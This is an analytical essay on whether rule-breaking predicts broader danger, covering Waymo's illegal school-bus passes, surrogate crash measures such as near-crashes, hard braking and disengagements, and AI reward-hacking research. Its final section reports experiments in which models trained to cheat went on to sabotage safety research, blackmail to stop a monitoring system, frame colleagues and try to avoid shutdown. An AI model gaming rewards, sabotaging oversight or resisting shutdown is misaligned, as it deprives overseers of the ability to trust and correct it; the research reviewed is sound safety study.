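School Bus Fleet's headline, *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026), is premature because the NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. But the worker's wrong answer is a different fault from the one in the recall. The software had stopped the car correctly, and correcting how it predicts a bus's movements would not have prevented this pass. Better software might have prevented it, for example by keeping the car still until the stop arms folded, whatever the worker said. A count of violations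 does not distinguish this pass from one caused entirely by software, though the two need different fixes.

On 25 March a Waymo car passed another Austin school bus while children were boarding. The NTSB added the incident to its investigation, according to Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*.

NHTSA replaced its first inquiry on 6 November 2026 with a recall query, which examines whether a company's remedy worked. The query covers 2,895 vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after Waymo finished its November correction. NHTSA keeps the total confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), and has not concluded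 that the correction failed. Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

Most of the incidents could have happened after the correction even if they had become much rarer, because the faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the correction was complete, and NHTSA's first inquiry stayed open for almost a year afterwards. The correction probably helped, but it did not solve the problem. In Austin, the district counted 19 passes in the roughly 14 weeks to 20 November and six more in the next 12 weeks, which included the winter holidays.

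Waymo's statement about citations is encouraging if it is complete, because the period since March includes the end of one school year and the start of the next. But a car gets a citation only if the pass is recorded. Koopman points out in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that Austin's cameras record passes reliably, while reports from Atlanta depend on someone noticing the car.

### Did Waymo offend 65 times as often?

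The most striking published comparison is in School Transportation News. Between mid-August and 10 February, drivers illegally passed Austin's school buses about 8,000 times. Greater Austin has 2.1 million vehicles, so that is one illegal pass for every 263 vehicles. Waymo had just over 100 cars there and 25 illegal passes, or about one for every four cars. Its rate per vehicle was therefore roughly 65 times as high.

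The counts of passes are a fair starting point, because cameras on the buses film driverless and human-driven cars alike, and police confirm each violation on video. No special reporting rule inflates the count for driverless cars, as one does for crashes. The problem is the denominator the article uses to turn these counts into rates.

Robotaxis drive much more than private cars, which are parked most of the day. NHTSA's figures of about 2,000 Waymo cars and two million miles a week imply 1,000 miles per car per week, or 52,000 a year. If an ordinary car covers 12,000 miles a year, each Waymo car drove more than four times as far, with more chances to meet a school bus. Counting by miles instead of vehicles reduces the ratio from 65 to about 15.

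The ratio may be lower still, because Waymo appears to have driven more in Austin than 100 average cars would. It had driven 21 million miles there by June 2026, nearly all since the start of 2025. Spread evenly, that comes to about 6.7 million miles between mid-August and 10 February, compared with 2.6 million for 100 cars at the fleet's average. The higher mileage gives a ratio of about six. Waymo was growing, so it probably drove somewhat less than an even share in those months, which would put the ratio above six. Koopman's own rough estimate was "perhaps 10x worse".

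| Basis of comparison | Waymo | Other vehicles | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 1 pass per 4 cars | 1 pass per 263 cars | 65 |
| Miles, assuming 100 Waymo cars | 1 per 100,000 miles | 1 per 1.5 million miles | 15 |
| Miles, from Waymo's Austin total | 1 per 270,000 miles | 1 per 1.5 million miles | 6 |
| Encounters with stopped buses | Not public | Not known | Not known |

It would be best to compare violations per encounter with a school bus. Many of the human miles were on freeways or in suburbs outside the school district, where drivers would not meet its buses, while Waymo's were concentrated in the city. Comparing by miles therefore probably makes Waymo look worse than it should. But robotaxis also drive late at night and at weekends, when school buses aren't running, which has the opposite effect.

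Whether Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses at a higher rate than human drivers depends on how many each group met, and those numbers are missing. Suppose, for illustration, that Waymo's cars met 5,000 stopped buses in Austin during those months. Their 25 passes would be one in every 200 encounters. Human drivers would have the same rate if they had met stopped buses 1.6 million times. Waymo's rate would be five times theirs if they had met eight million, and half theirs if they had met 800,000.

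According to Blad, Waymo told a local news station in January that its performance around school buses was "superior to human drivers" and that its cars handled "thousands of school bus encounters weekly" across the country. Neither statement gives a rate for Austin. In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each of its cars had encountered a stopped school bus (*Information Request ID PE25013-1*, 2025). Comparing Waymo with human drivers would require that figure and an estimate from the district of how many human drivers stopped.

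### Repeat offenders and a fleet with one program

School Transportation News also reports that only 1% of people ticketed for passing an Austin school bus do it again, while Waymo's cars "repeated the mistake 24 times". Koopman puts the repeat rate for people at 2%.

The low human figure is weaker evidence about the effect of tickets than it seems, because any one driver rarely gets caught passing a bus, with or without an earlier ticket. The rate for ticketed drivers, one in 100, is higher than the one in 263 for all vehicles, although the two figures may cover different periods. Ticketed drivers could therefore still be more likely than average to offend, as we'd expect if the violation reflects a lasting trait.

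Waymo has no equivalent of this repeat rate. A ticket may teach a person that the law exists or make them more careful, but it has no effect on the two million other drivers in the area. Waymo's cars all run the same program, so a ticket for one car has no effect on its driving until engineers alter the program, and the alteration then applies to every car.

The answer also depends on whether the offender is the car or the program. If 25 passes fell at random on 100 identical cars, about 22 different cars would be responsible and only about three passes would be repeats. Most of those cars would seem to have stopped after one offence, even if their software had never changed. If the program is treated as a single driver, all 25 passes belong to the same offender.

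Koopman takes the second view and argues that a person with dozens of such violations would probably have lost their licence. But that person would also have driven 6.7 million miles, which would take about 560 years at 12,000 miles a year. A licensing authority would need to adjust its limit for mileage, because any large fleet would eventually exceed a fixed limit, however well it drove.

The change in the rate of passes after each correction is a fairer test of whether Waymo learns from its violations. The rate did fall in Austin, but the December passes came after Waymo had told the district that the problem was fixed, so its assurance was poor evidence that the correction had worked.

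### A sign without its meaning, or a rare danger

Waymo's supporters can argue that these violations are not the warning sign they would be in a person. The company's cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, and in Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025), Waymo claimed a rate twelve times lower for pedestrians. If the illegal passes were a sign of general recklessness, the crash rates should be higher. A reader who replied to Koopman adds that most people commit ten or more moving violations a day, and asks whether a few rare failures are acceptable in exchange for many fewer deaths and injuries.

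The origin of the fault supports this view because it resembles the software gap in the invented fleet, where breaking a rule did not indicate a car's general risk of crashing. Waymo also says that a car's sensors still worked fully while it passed a bus, so it could have braked for a child.

The opposing argument is that the school bus rule protects against one event, a child stepping out from in front of a bus into the path of a car. Koopman objects to waiting until a robotaxi kills a child before acting. A low total crash rate is weak evidence that robotaxis are safe around school buses, because these encounters are a tiny part of all driving and an average over millions of miles could hide a serious weakness in handling them.

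The absence of collisions doesn't settle the matter either, because we would expect a clean record over 25 passes from careful and careless drivers alike. By the rule of thumb used for Nevada's driving test, 25 passes without a collision are consistent with a collision in as many as 12% of passes. People who pass school buses illegally also nearly always do so without hurting anyone. School Transportation News cites an estimate of 43.5 million illegal passes a year in the United States. If ten of those killed a child (an invented number), the chance of a death in any 25 passes would be about one in 174,000.

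That calculation also supports the case for Waymo. If its passes are no more dangerous than a human driver's, the expected harm from 25 of them is very small compared with the injuries its cars avoid elsewhere. But nobody knows whether they are more dangerous. Waymo told Fox Business that its cars had proceeded cautiously when no one was present, though Austin's records include a car that stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street, according to Claims Journal.

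A crash in Santa Monica, California, in January 2026 gives some idea of how the cars react to a child in the road. A girl ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near her school, apparently with no school bus involved. Waymo says its car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her, and that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. She had minor injuries. One crash can't establish how well the cars would react beside a school bus, and the comparison with a human driver comes from Waymo's own model.

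These two arguments apply to different questions. Waymo's crash record is direct and extensive evidence of its overall crash rate, so anyone predicting that rate can mostly ignore the school bus violations. But the violations are the better evidence of whether the cars are safe around school buses, because the violation is itself the dangerous act. The crash record is of little use there, since a software release introduced the fault and the 100 million miles that Waymo's system had driven by July 2025 could not have revealed it.

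Taking the violations seriously also doesn't require giving up the benefits of driverless cars. The school district asked Waymo to pause only during the mornings and afternoons of school days. Even that pause would lead some passengers to ride with human drivers, who have more injury crashes. Waymo could have made a stronger case for refusing if it had published how often its cars passed the stopped school buses they encountered.

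### California's notices of noncompliance

Until 1 July 2026, police in California could not ticket a driverless car for breaking traffic rules, according to KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets*. Now an officer who sees an apparent violation can issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer. *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles* reports that the notice goes to the manufacturer because the state considers the company responsible for correcting the behavior.

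Under California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), the officer can leave the notice in the car, hand it to a manufacturer's representative at the scene or send it to the manufacturer. The manufacturer must forward it to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks it for priority review because the car's driving seemed to put people at risk. The DMV may restrict, suspend or revoke the permit of a manufacturer that misses these deadlines.

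The notice suits software better than a $300 ticket because it goes to the people who can change the program and to the agency that can limit where it drives. The priority mark also distinguishes an awkward turn from driving past children boarding a school bus, though both would count the same in a simple total of violations.

No count of the notices appears to be public yet. San Francisco's parking tickets measure something different, but they show how such counts can mislead. Waymo's cars got 589 tickets in 2024, 4,178 in 2025 and 4,131 in 2026 up to 19 July, according to Gazetteer SF's *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets* (2026). Use of Waymo in the city surged over the same period, so the increase doesn't show that its cars became worse at parking.

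The number of notices will also depend on how often police watch driverless cars and choose to write one. Unlike Austin's bus cameras, patrol officers won't record every violation, and they may watch a newly famous fleet more closely than other traffic. Researchers could test whether notices predict crashes only if the DMV published them with mileage, dates and software versions. They could then check whether software releases with more notices per mile also have more crashes.

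## Near-misses, hard braking and driver takeovers

Traffic violations are recorded only when a police officer or camera catches them. A car's own sensors can log its close calls on every trip, and close calls are far more common than crashes. Researchers call these events surrogate safety measures when they count them in place of crashes. For automated cars, the main candidates are near-crashes, hard braking and disengagements, in which a human driver takes over from the software.

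The idea of counting near-misses comes from factories. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, estimated that for every accident with a major injury there were 29 with minor injuries and 300 with none. Safety managers drew these figures as a triangle and concluded that fewer accidents at the base would mean fewer serious injuries at the top. Critics say that nobody can check the figures against Heinrich's original records, and that the ratio varies with the kind of accident. Minor and fatal accidents also often have different causes. For example, preventing trips on a factory's stairs reduces minor injuries but doesn't make a fatal explosion less likely.

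### Near-crashes among human drivers

*Evaluating the Relationship Between Near-Crashes and Crashes* (Guo, Klauer and colleagues, 2010) tested the idea using video and sensor recordings of ordinary drivers from the 100-Car Study. The researchers counted any measurable contact as a crash, even at low speed. A near-crash was any situation in which someone had to brake, steer or accelerate close to the vehicle's limits to avoid a crash. In studies like this one, near-crashes are roughly 10 to 15 times as frequent as crashes.

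Guo and colleagues set two conditions for using near-crashes as a surrogate for crashes. Near-crashes and crashes must have the same or similar causes, and circumstances that produce more of one must also produce more of the other.

The researchers could check the causes only indirectly, by comparing contributing factors such as drowsiness or an icy road. Crashes averaged 2.04 such factors and near-crashes 2.14, and no factor appeared only in crashes. The evidence on frequency was more direct. In their equation, each additional near-crash multiplied a driver's expected number of crashes by 1.23, so a driver with no near-crashes would expect about 0.10 crashes during the study, a driver with five 0.28, and a driver with ten 0.81.

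However, the ratio of crashes to near-crashes varied with traffic density, road shape and surface condition. When the researchers added near-crashes to the crash data, their estimates became more precise, but every factor they examined looked less dangerous than it did from crashes alone. One likely reason is that some factors affect how a conflict ends as well as how often one begins. A drowsy driver may not react at all, so more of that driver's conflicts will end in crashes rather than near-crashes.

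*Re-evaluating the Use of Near-Crashes as Surrogates for Crashes* (2026), a newer study from Virginia Tech, examines whether the severity of a near-crash matters. Researchers rated the severity of 2,000 near-crashes from SHRP 2, a much larger recording project, and compared them with crashes and normal driving. They concluded that near-crashes are useful for studying crashes of moderate and high severity, but that more work is needed on their value for the most extreme crashes. Researchers most need a surrogate for these extreme crashes because even a large fleet has very few of them.

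### What happens when the driver reacts differently

Guo and colleagues found one large difference between crashes and near-crashes. Drivers reacted in 95% of near-crashes but in only 66% of crashes. In conflicts with the vehicle ahead, they reacted in all 377 near-crashes and in 5 of the 14 crashes. The difference is partly due to the definition, since an event counts as a near-crash only if someone takes evasive action. But reacting also helped. Overall, conflicts ended in a crash 6% of the time when the driver reacted and 38% of the time when the driver did not.

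Guo and colleagues did not think this ruled out near-crashes as a way to study risks such as drowsiness or bad weather, because a driver's reaction is not itself a risk factor of that kind. It is a more serious problem for anyone comparing people with software. If *q* is the share of conflicts that end without a crash, then:

crashes ÷ near-crashes = (1 − q) ÷ q

A system that reacts faster or slower than people, or that detects different things, will have a different *q* and therefore a different ratio. The table compares the drivers in the 100-Car Study with two hypothetical systems.

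| Driver | Conflicts | Share avoided | Near-crashes | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in the study | 828 | 92% | 760 | 68 |
| System with quick reactions | 828 | 99% | 820 | 8 |
| System that has few conflicts but reacts badly | 400 | 75% | 300 | 100 |

The system with quick reactions has 88% fewer crashes than the people but 8% more near-crashes, because it turns crashes into near-crashes. The human ratio of about 11 near-crashes per crash would predict 73 crashes for this system, which is a false alarm. The system that reacts badly has 61% fewer near-crashes than the people. The same ratio would predict 27 crashes for it, but it has 100, so its low near-crash count is falsely reassuring.

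A count of evasive actions can also miss the worst failures. If a car fails to detect a pedestrian and passes within a metre of them, it will not brake or swerve, and its log will show nothing unusual.

A company with enough crashes could calculate its own ratio and use that instead of the human one. It would have to recheck the ratio after any update that changed how its cars react.

### Time-to-collision

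Researchers can measure how close two vehicles came to hitting each other instead of relying on reactions. Time-to-collision is the gap between the vehicles divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A car 20 metres behind another and gaining on it by 10 metres per second has a time-to-collision of two seconds. Researchers choose a threshold and count a conflict whenever the time falls below it.

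Syed and Hasan (2023), in *A Co-Simulation Study to Assess the Impacts of Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, simulated traffic leaving Florida ahead of a hurricane. They used a threshold of 1.5 seconds for human drivers and 0.5 seconds for automated vehicles. They justified the lower figure by citing earlier simulation studies and arguing that automated vehicles react faster. Neither reason is based on a link between the threshold and real crashes of automated vehicles.

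We can see what the lower figure assumes by working out how much time a driver needs to avoid hitting a vehicle that is moving at a steady speed:

time needed = reaction time + closing speed ÷ (2 × braking rate)

Faster reactions reduce only the first part, so cutting the threshold by a whole second means assuming that the automated car reacts a whole second sooner than a person. Drivers take an average of 1.13 seconds to brake, according to earlier research summarized in *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (Song, Chitturi and Noyce, 2021). The automated car would have to begin braking in about 0.13 seconds, which is very little time to detect a danger, choose a response and apply the brakes.

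The second part of the sum is the same for any car with the same brakes. In Syed and Hasan's simulation, vehicles could slow by at most 6.5 metres per second every second. A car closing at more than 6.5 metres per second, or about 15 mph, would therefore need more than half a second to avoid a collision by braking, even if it reacted instantly. A car closing at 10 metres per second with 0.6 seconds left could not brake in time, yet the simulation would not count a conflict.

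Using two thresholds can also make automated cars look safer than they are. A one-second gap counts as a conflict when a person is driving but not when software is, even if the cars move identically. Syed and Hasan reported up to 42.5% fewer potential collisions when a quarter of the vehicles were automated and able to communicate. The thresholds probably don't explain the whole reduction, because if conflicts were spread evenly across vehicles, removing every one that belonged to the automated quarter would reduce the count by only 25%. But reporting the results with the same threshold for every vehicle would show how much of the benefit came from better driving.

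A lower threshold for automated cars also doesn't reflect the reaction times of other people on the road, because pedestrians and nearby drivers react no faster when the approaching car is automated.

### Hard braking by place, driver and fleet

Hard braking is easier to record than time-to-collision because the car only has to measure its own speed. *From Lagging to Leading* (Li, Shahane and colleagues, January 2026) matched hard-braking events from cars using Google's Android Auto with ten years of police-reported crashes in California and Virginia. Stretches of road with more hard braking per mile also had more crashes per mile, after the researchers adjusted for features such as road type and ramps. One merge between two busy freeways in the San Francisco Bay Area had more than 70 times as much hard braking as the average California freeway, and more than 80 crashes in ten years.

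This is good evidence that hard braking can identify dangerous places. It doesn't show that a driver who brakes hard is dangerous, because careful drivers also have to brake hard at a badly designed merge. The braking data came from recent months and the crashes from earlier years. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the link can therefore reflect only things that change slowly, such as road layout and local driving habits. A robotaxi fleet with many difficult merges on its routes would brake hard often, even if it drove well.

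Even for roads, the link between hard braking and crashes was much stronger in Virginia than in California. Li and colleagues related the crash rate to the logarithm of the hard-braking rate, with a coefficient of 0.23 in Virginia and 0.02 in California. If they used natural logarithms, twice as much hard braking went with about 17% more crashes in Virginia and about 1% more in California.

Other research does link hard braking to individual human drivers. The California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons*, which explains rules the state proposed in 2025, cites an insurer's finding that drivers who brake hard more often are more likely to have an accident. It also cites a study that found that a braking threshold of 0.47g, a little under half the acceleration due to gravity, best identified problem drivers. Another study it quotes says that hard braking typically indicates "a shortfall in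 reaction time for the driver".

That explanation may not apply to software. An automated car might brake hard because it mistook a plastic bag for a solid object, or because it reacted promptly when another driver cut in. A count of hard-braking events includes both the mistake and the good driving.

Hard braking could also cause crashes if drivers behind don't expect it. *Comparison of Automated Vehicle Struck-from-Behind Crash Rates with National Rates* (Goodall, 2021) covers automated cars that companies tested in California between 2014 and early 2020. Other vehicles hit these cars from behind 17.2 times per million miles, compared with 3.6 for human drivers in SHRP 2. Both figures include minor bumps that nobody would report to the police.

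Much of this gap came from where the cars drove. In business and industrial areas, human drivers were hit from behind 7.6 times per million miles. Waymo's rate in Mountain View was 10.4, while its competitor Cruise had a rate of 43.6 in the busier streets of downtown San Francisco. The companies' cars were more likely to be stationary than moving when someone hit them. Goodall therefore thought that where and when the cars stopped was a more plausible cause than sudden braking. An engineer who counted hard braking would learn little about a car that stopped gently where the driver behind expected it to keep going.

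These results come from old software with a human in the driver's seat. In the insurance institute's more recent comparison, other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's driverless cars less often per mile than they rear-ended human-driven cars.

### Why disengagements were a poor measure

From 2014, California required companies testing automated cars to report disengagements. People often treated a low rate as a sign of good software, because each disengagement seemed to show a situation the car could not handle.

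Very few disengagements led to crashes. Song and colleagues cite one study that found a crash after 0.8% of disengagements and another that found one after every 178. Of the 168 crashes they analysed themselves, 24% involved a disengagement. These figures don't measure how dangerous the disengagements that didn't end in a crash were. Some drivers may have taken over when the car was in no difficulty, and others may have prevented a death.

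Companies could also influence the count through their instructions to drivers. Suppose one company tells its drivers to take over whenever they have any doubt, and they do so every 1,000 miles. Another tells its drivers to wait until a crash seems likely, and they take over every 20,000 miles. The second company's software would look 20 times better even if the two programs were identical, and its testing would be more dangerous. A company could also lower its rate by testing on easy roads.

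*Measuring Automated Vehicle Safety* (Fraade-Blanar, Blumenthal and colleagues, 2018), a report for the research organization RAND, listed disengagements among the possible early measures of safety. But it said that a measure must be valid, feasible, reliable and "non-manipulatable", and disengagements fail the last requirement. California's announcement of the latest figures, *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026), said that the disengagement reports "are not designed for comparative analysis across companies". The reports also left out commercial services, because companies did not have to report disengagements under a deployment permit.

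### California's replacement measures

California's 2025 proposal would have expanded disengagement reporting by making the reports monthly and including takeovers that a company's simulations later showed to be unnecessary. Companies objected that many takeovers are routine or precautionary. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, an industry group, added that counting them could discourage test drivers from stepping in early. The state dropped disengagement reporting from the rules it adopted in April 2026. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* says that disengagements "did not provide meaningful safety insights".

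Companies must now report three other kinds of event:

- A system failure occurs when a fault stops the software from driving reliably and the test driver takes over because of it.
- An immobilization occurs when a driverless car stops and a person has to drive it, control it remotely or tow it away.
- A braking event occurs when a car slows by at least 3 metres per second (about 7 mph), braking harder than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 mph or more.

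Reports of system failures leave out most routine takeovers, but companies still have some control over the count. If a driver takes over because the car is drifting toward the wrong lane, the company has to decide whether the software had a fault or the driver was being careful. The state can ask for more information, but only if it knows that something happened.

Immobilizations are easier to interpret because a stopped car can block traffic or an ambulance, whether or not the stop predicts a crash. California became interested in them after reports in 2021 and 2022 of driverless cars stopping in the road. However, fewer immobilizations could mean a higher risk of crashes, because a company could reduce them by programming its cars to keep going when they are unsure what to do.

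The braking rule depends most on evidence from people. California chose its original threshold of 0.5g from studies of human drivers, and the final figure of 5 metres per second squared is almost the same. In its response to Waymo's comments, the California DMV refused to raise the threshold to 8, saying this would exclude many conflicts that matter for safety.

The state limited the reports to faster roads, partly to avoid counting harmless or sensible braking, and because unexpected braking is more likely to cause a collision on those roads. The data will therefore not include a car that brakes for a child on a 25 mph street. Companies only have to report braking that happens during testing, according to the California DMV, so the count leaves out commercial rides.

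The details in each report may be more useful than the number of reports. Companies must give the type of object that made the car brake, its distance and the closing speed. The distance divided by the closing speed is the time-to-collision. A car that braked hard for an object 20 metres away while closing at 5 metres per second had four seconds left and probably overreacted. A car that braked for an object 6 metres away while closing at 8 metres per second had 0.75 seconds left, so it either faced a sudden danger or noticed it late.

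Companies also objected to the cost. The Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association estimated that the proposed reporting would cost more than $34 million a year, while the state estimated about $6 million to $7 million. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety wanted more data, including disengagements and mileage for each software version. Researchers would need mileage by version to check whether an update that increased hard braking also led to more crashes.

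Waymo wanted the state to compare companies' crash rates with those of human drivers instead. Crash rates are the more direct measure for Waymo, which has driven hundreds of millions of miles. The California DMV rejected the proposal because new and small companies would have too few crashes to analyze. At the human rate of about four police-reported crashes per million miles, a company that had completed the 50,000 miles required for a testing phase would expect only about 0.2 crashes. Surrogate measures may be the only on-road evidence for such a company, even though their value is uncertain.

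### Comparing a close call with a simulated driver

Another way to judge a close call is to ask what a competent driver would have done in the same situation. A reference driver model estimates this by simulation. Waymo and Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands presented one in 2026. Such models generally estimate when an attentive driver would have noticed the danger, add a realistic response time and calculate what braking or steering would have achieved. Comparing the car with a person one event at a time avoids the problem of differing ratios.

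After its car hit a girl in Santa Monica, Waymo used a comparison of this kind to claim that an attentive person would have hit her at about 14 mph instead of under 6. A car has more than five times as much kinetic energy at 14 mph as at 6 mph, so the difference matters for how badly a child is hurt.

A rough calculation shows how much the claim depends on the model's response time. If the car and the simulated person both brake at a steady 8 metres per second squared, the person hits at 14 mph rather than the car's 6 mph solely because they start braking about a quarter of a second later. A real person would hit at about 12 mph if the model's response time were a tenth of a second too long, and at about 16 mph if it were a tenth of a second too short. Errors of that size would change the margin, but the car would still do better.

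Someone other than Waymo could check such a claim. California requires automated cars to save sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision, and companies to keep it for three years. The requirement doesn't cover close calls that end without a collision, so an outside researcher would see only those the company chose to release.

The starting speed may matter more than the response time. If the simulated person also starts at 17 mph, like the car, the comparison tests only how well each driver reacts once the child appears. Under the same braking assumption, a person driving at 12 mph would have stopped before reaching her if their response time was longer than about 0.3 seconds. The Waymo car would probably have stopped in time from that speed too. To judge the car's driving as a whole, investigators would also have to decide how fast a careful driver should pass a double-parked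 SUV near a school.

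## Cheating on a task as a sign of wider misbehaviour

People use near-misses and hard braking to predict only crashes, but they draw much broader conclusions from cheating. An employer who catches someone padding an expense claim may stop trusting that person with customers' money, or with anything else, because a small act of dishonesty looks like a sign of character. AI models also cheat on tasks, and researchers have run experiments to test whether a model that cheats will misbehave in other ways.

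### Dishonesty in people

In the 1920s, Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of American schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal in different situations. Children who were dishonest in one situation were only a little more likely to be dishonest in another, with an average correlation slightly above 0.2. A 2007 meta-analysis of workplace misconduct by Berry, Ones and Sackett found a stronger correlation, about 0.6, between offences against colleagues and offences against the employer, though much of that evidence comes from workers describing their own conduct.

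Some employers give applicants integrity tests, which ask about honesty and attitudes to rule-breaking. *Assessing key soft skills in organizational contexts* cites research linking integrity to better job performance and less harmful behavior at work. A 2012 meta-analysis by Van Iddekinge and colleagues found that test scores had a correlation of 0.42 with misconduct that workers admitted to, but only 0.15 with misconduct in employers' records or other people's reports. A correlation of 0.15 accounts for about 2% of the variation in that misconduct.

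Researchers often check one questionnaire against others, which may make the tests look better than they are. *Integrity situational judgement test for medical school selection* compared a new test with measures of honesty, student misconduct and deliberate rule-breaking in organizations. Someone who wants to look honest can give reassuring answers to all of them. So the idea of a dishonest character has some truth, but it is a weak guide to what a particular person will do.

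### How a model learns to cheat

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Reward hacking is earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend. For example, a model asked to write a sorting program might write one that recognizes the test inputs and returns the expected answers. This gets the same score as a program that actually sorts, so training makes the model more likely to cheat this way again.

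*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) argues that large language models have made reward hacking more serious because they can reason about how someone is evaluating them. People who cheat, such as students who copy answers, usually know that it's forbidden and risk punishment. But a model may hack thousands of times in training and get a reward each time, so it isn't obvious that the habit reflects a willingness to break other rules.

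### From bad code to bad behavior in general

In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples of code with security holes that the users had not asked for and the answers did not mention. This narrow training made GPT-4o misaligned on subjects unrelated to code, meaning that it acted against the intentions or interests of the people it should serve. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that it praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. About a fifth of its answers to a chosen set of questions were misaligned, compared with almost none from the original model. Betley and colleagues named this effect emergent misalignment.

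The researchers also trained models on two comparison sets. One contained secure code, and the other contained the same insecure code but with users requesting it for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a security class. Neither set made the models broadly misaligned in the original tests. Training on insecure code was therefore not enough to cause the wider change, which depended on what the request implied about the assistant writing the code.

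In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Taylor and colleagues trained models on milder material, more than a thousand examples of cheating on harmless tasks such as writing a poem to suit a flawed grading rule. After this training, GPT-4.1 wrote fantasies about dictatorship and tried to avoid being shut down, but not every model they trained became misaligned in this way.

Both teams had models imitate examples of bad behavior, but in November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied a model that learned to cheat through reinforcement learning on coding tasks used in the company's real training. They first gave it information about possible hacks. As it learned to use them, it also began to cooperate with malicious users and reason about harmful goals. In one test, it tried to sabotage safety research 12% of the time.

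### When the training prompt permits the hack

MacDiarmid and colleagues then repeated the training with a line in the prompt that presented reward hacking as acceptable. The model still hacked more than 99% of the time, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. Researchers call this method inoculation prompting.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the result with Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. They used 103 coding problems and made the tests incorrect, so that cheating was the way to get a high score. The prompt described the possible hacks. For comparison, they trained other copies of the model on a version of the tasks with the loopholes closed.

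Afterwards, Jose and Stastny gave the models simulated conversations designed to bring out bad behavior, and two longer scenarios. In one scenario, the model could use blackmail to stop the introduction of a system that would monitor it. In the other, it could invent a violation by a human colleague to gain more influence. They averaged the results into a single score, where higher means more misbehavior.

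| How the model trained | Did it learn to hack? | Wider misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| Loopholes closed | No | No clear increase |
| Loopholes open | Yes | 0.25 to 0.36 across five runs |
| Loopholes open, with permission in the prompt | Yes | About the same as models that never hacked |
| Documents approving of hacking first, then loopholes open | Yes | 0.37 to 0.55 across four runs |

The number of hacks alone can't distinguish models trained with permission to hack from models trained without it. Predictions of blackmail based on that number would therefore be roughly right for one group and a false alarm for the other. Permission during training is an omitted variable, because it affects whether a model blackmails but isn't included in the score.

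For people, too, permission changes what an act reveals about them. Bluffing at poker is not evidence that someone would lie to their friends, because the game allows bluffing. Models are unusual because the developer can give permission by adding a sentence to the training prompt, and an outsider who later sees the model cheat cannot tell whether the developer did so.

### Why cheating would spread to other behavior

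One explanation is that models learn from human writing that cheaters tend to be bad people. Training a model to cheat then strengthens a character, or persona, that it can already imitate, along with that character's other habits. Permission to cheat, given in the prompt, would prevent this because a helpful assistant could also do what the prompt allows.

Researchers have tested this explanation by looking for the persona inside models. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, compared models' internal activity before and after harmful training. They found that a pattern linked to toxic characters predicted whether a model would become misaligned. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports a more direct experiment, in which blocking a related pattern throughout training cut the rate of broad misalignment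 from 27.7% to zero. Adding the pattern to a model that had received no harmful training raised its rate to as much as 45.4%.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues then searched a million web documents for text that matched such patterns and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful uses of power.

Together these results make the persona explanation fairly convincing for models trained on bad examples. They also suggest an odd reason why a human warning sign might carry over to models. A lasting trait may produce both small and large dishonesty in people, while in a model the two may go together because so much of its training text was written by people who believe they go together.

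If so, training a model on different documents should change what its cheating predicts. Jose and Stastny tested this by training Llama on about 19,000 invented documents that described reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences. When that model later learned to hack, it based its answers to ethical questions on consequences much more often. Learning to hack had no such effect on a model that had not been trained on the documents.

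Jose and Stastny had less success in breaking the existing link between hacking and bad behavior. They trained a model on about 56,000 documents that presented hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws, and it came to describe hacking favorably, even when challenged. But after learning to hack, it misbehaved more than models not trained on the documents. As with the questionnaires, the model's statements about its values predicted its behavior poorly. Jose and Stastny suspect that a few hundred million words of new text can create a new association more easily than they can override one from the model's original training. They tested only one model and one set of tasks, so a larger effort might work.

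### Replications with weaker results

The UK government's AI Security Institute tried to reproduce Anthropic's study with four open models. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) report that the models consistently learned to hack but became misaligned only in some runs. The most misaligned models that learned about the hacks from the prompt showed misaligned behaviour at average rates of 4.0% to 6.4% across six tests. One small model that learned about them from documents reached 12.8%, mostly because it framed a colleague in 65% of attempts at one of the tests.

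Some of this was not due to hacking, since one of the comparison models, which had the same training without the chance to hack, also drifted slightly toward misalignment. The largest model, GPT-OSS 120B, hardly changed in one version of the experiment and became less misaligned in another, so treating its cheating as a sign of sabotage would have been a false alarm.

Golechha and colleagues also found no clear benefit from permission. They trained one small model six times, each with a different instruction about hacking, and the highest rates in two of the tests came from runs with inoculation prompts. Chance could explain this, since each instruction had only one run. Jose and Stastny's result is more reliable because they used five runs per condition, but it comes from a single model. The open models may also be less prone to emergent misalignment from any cause. When Golechha and colleagues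 trained one of them on insecure code, as Betley and colleagues had done, its average misalignment rose by only about 4 percentage points.

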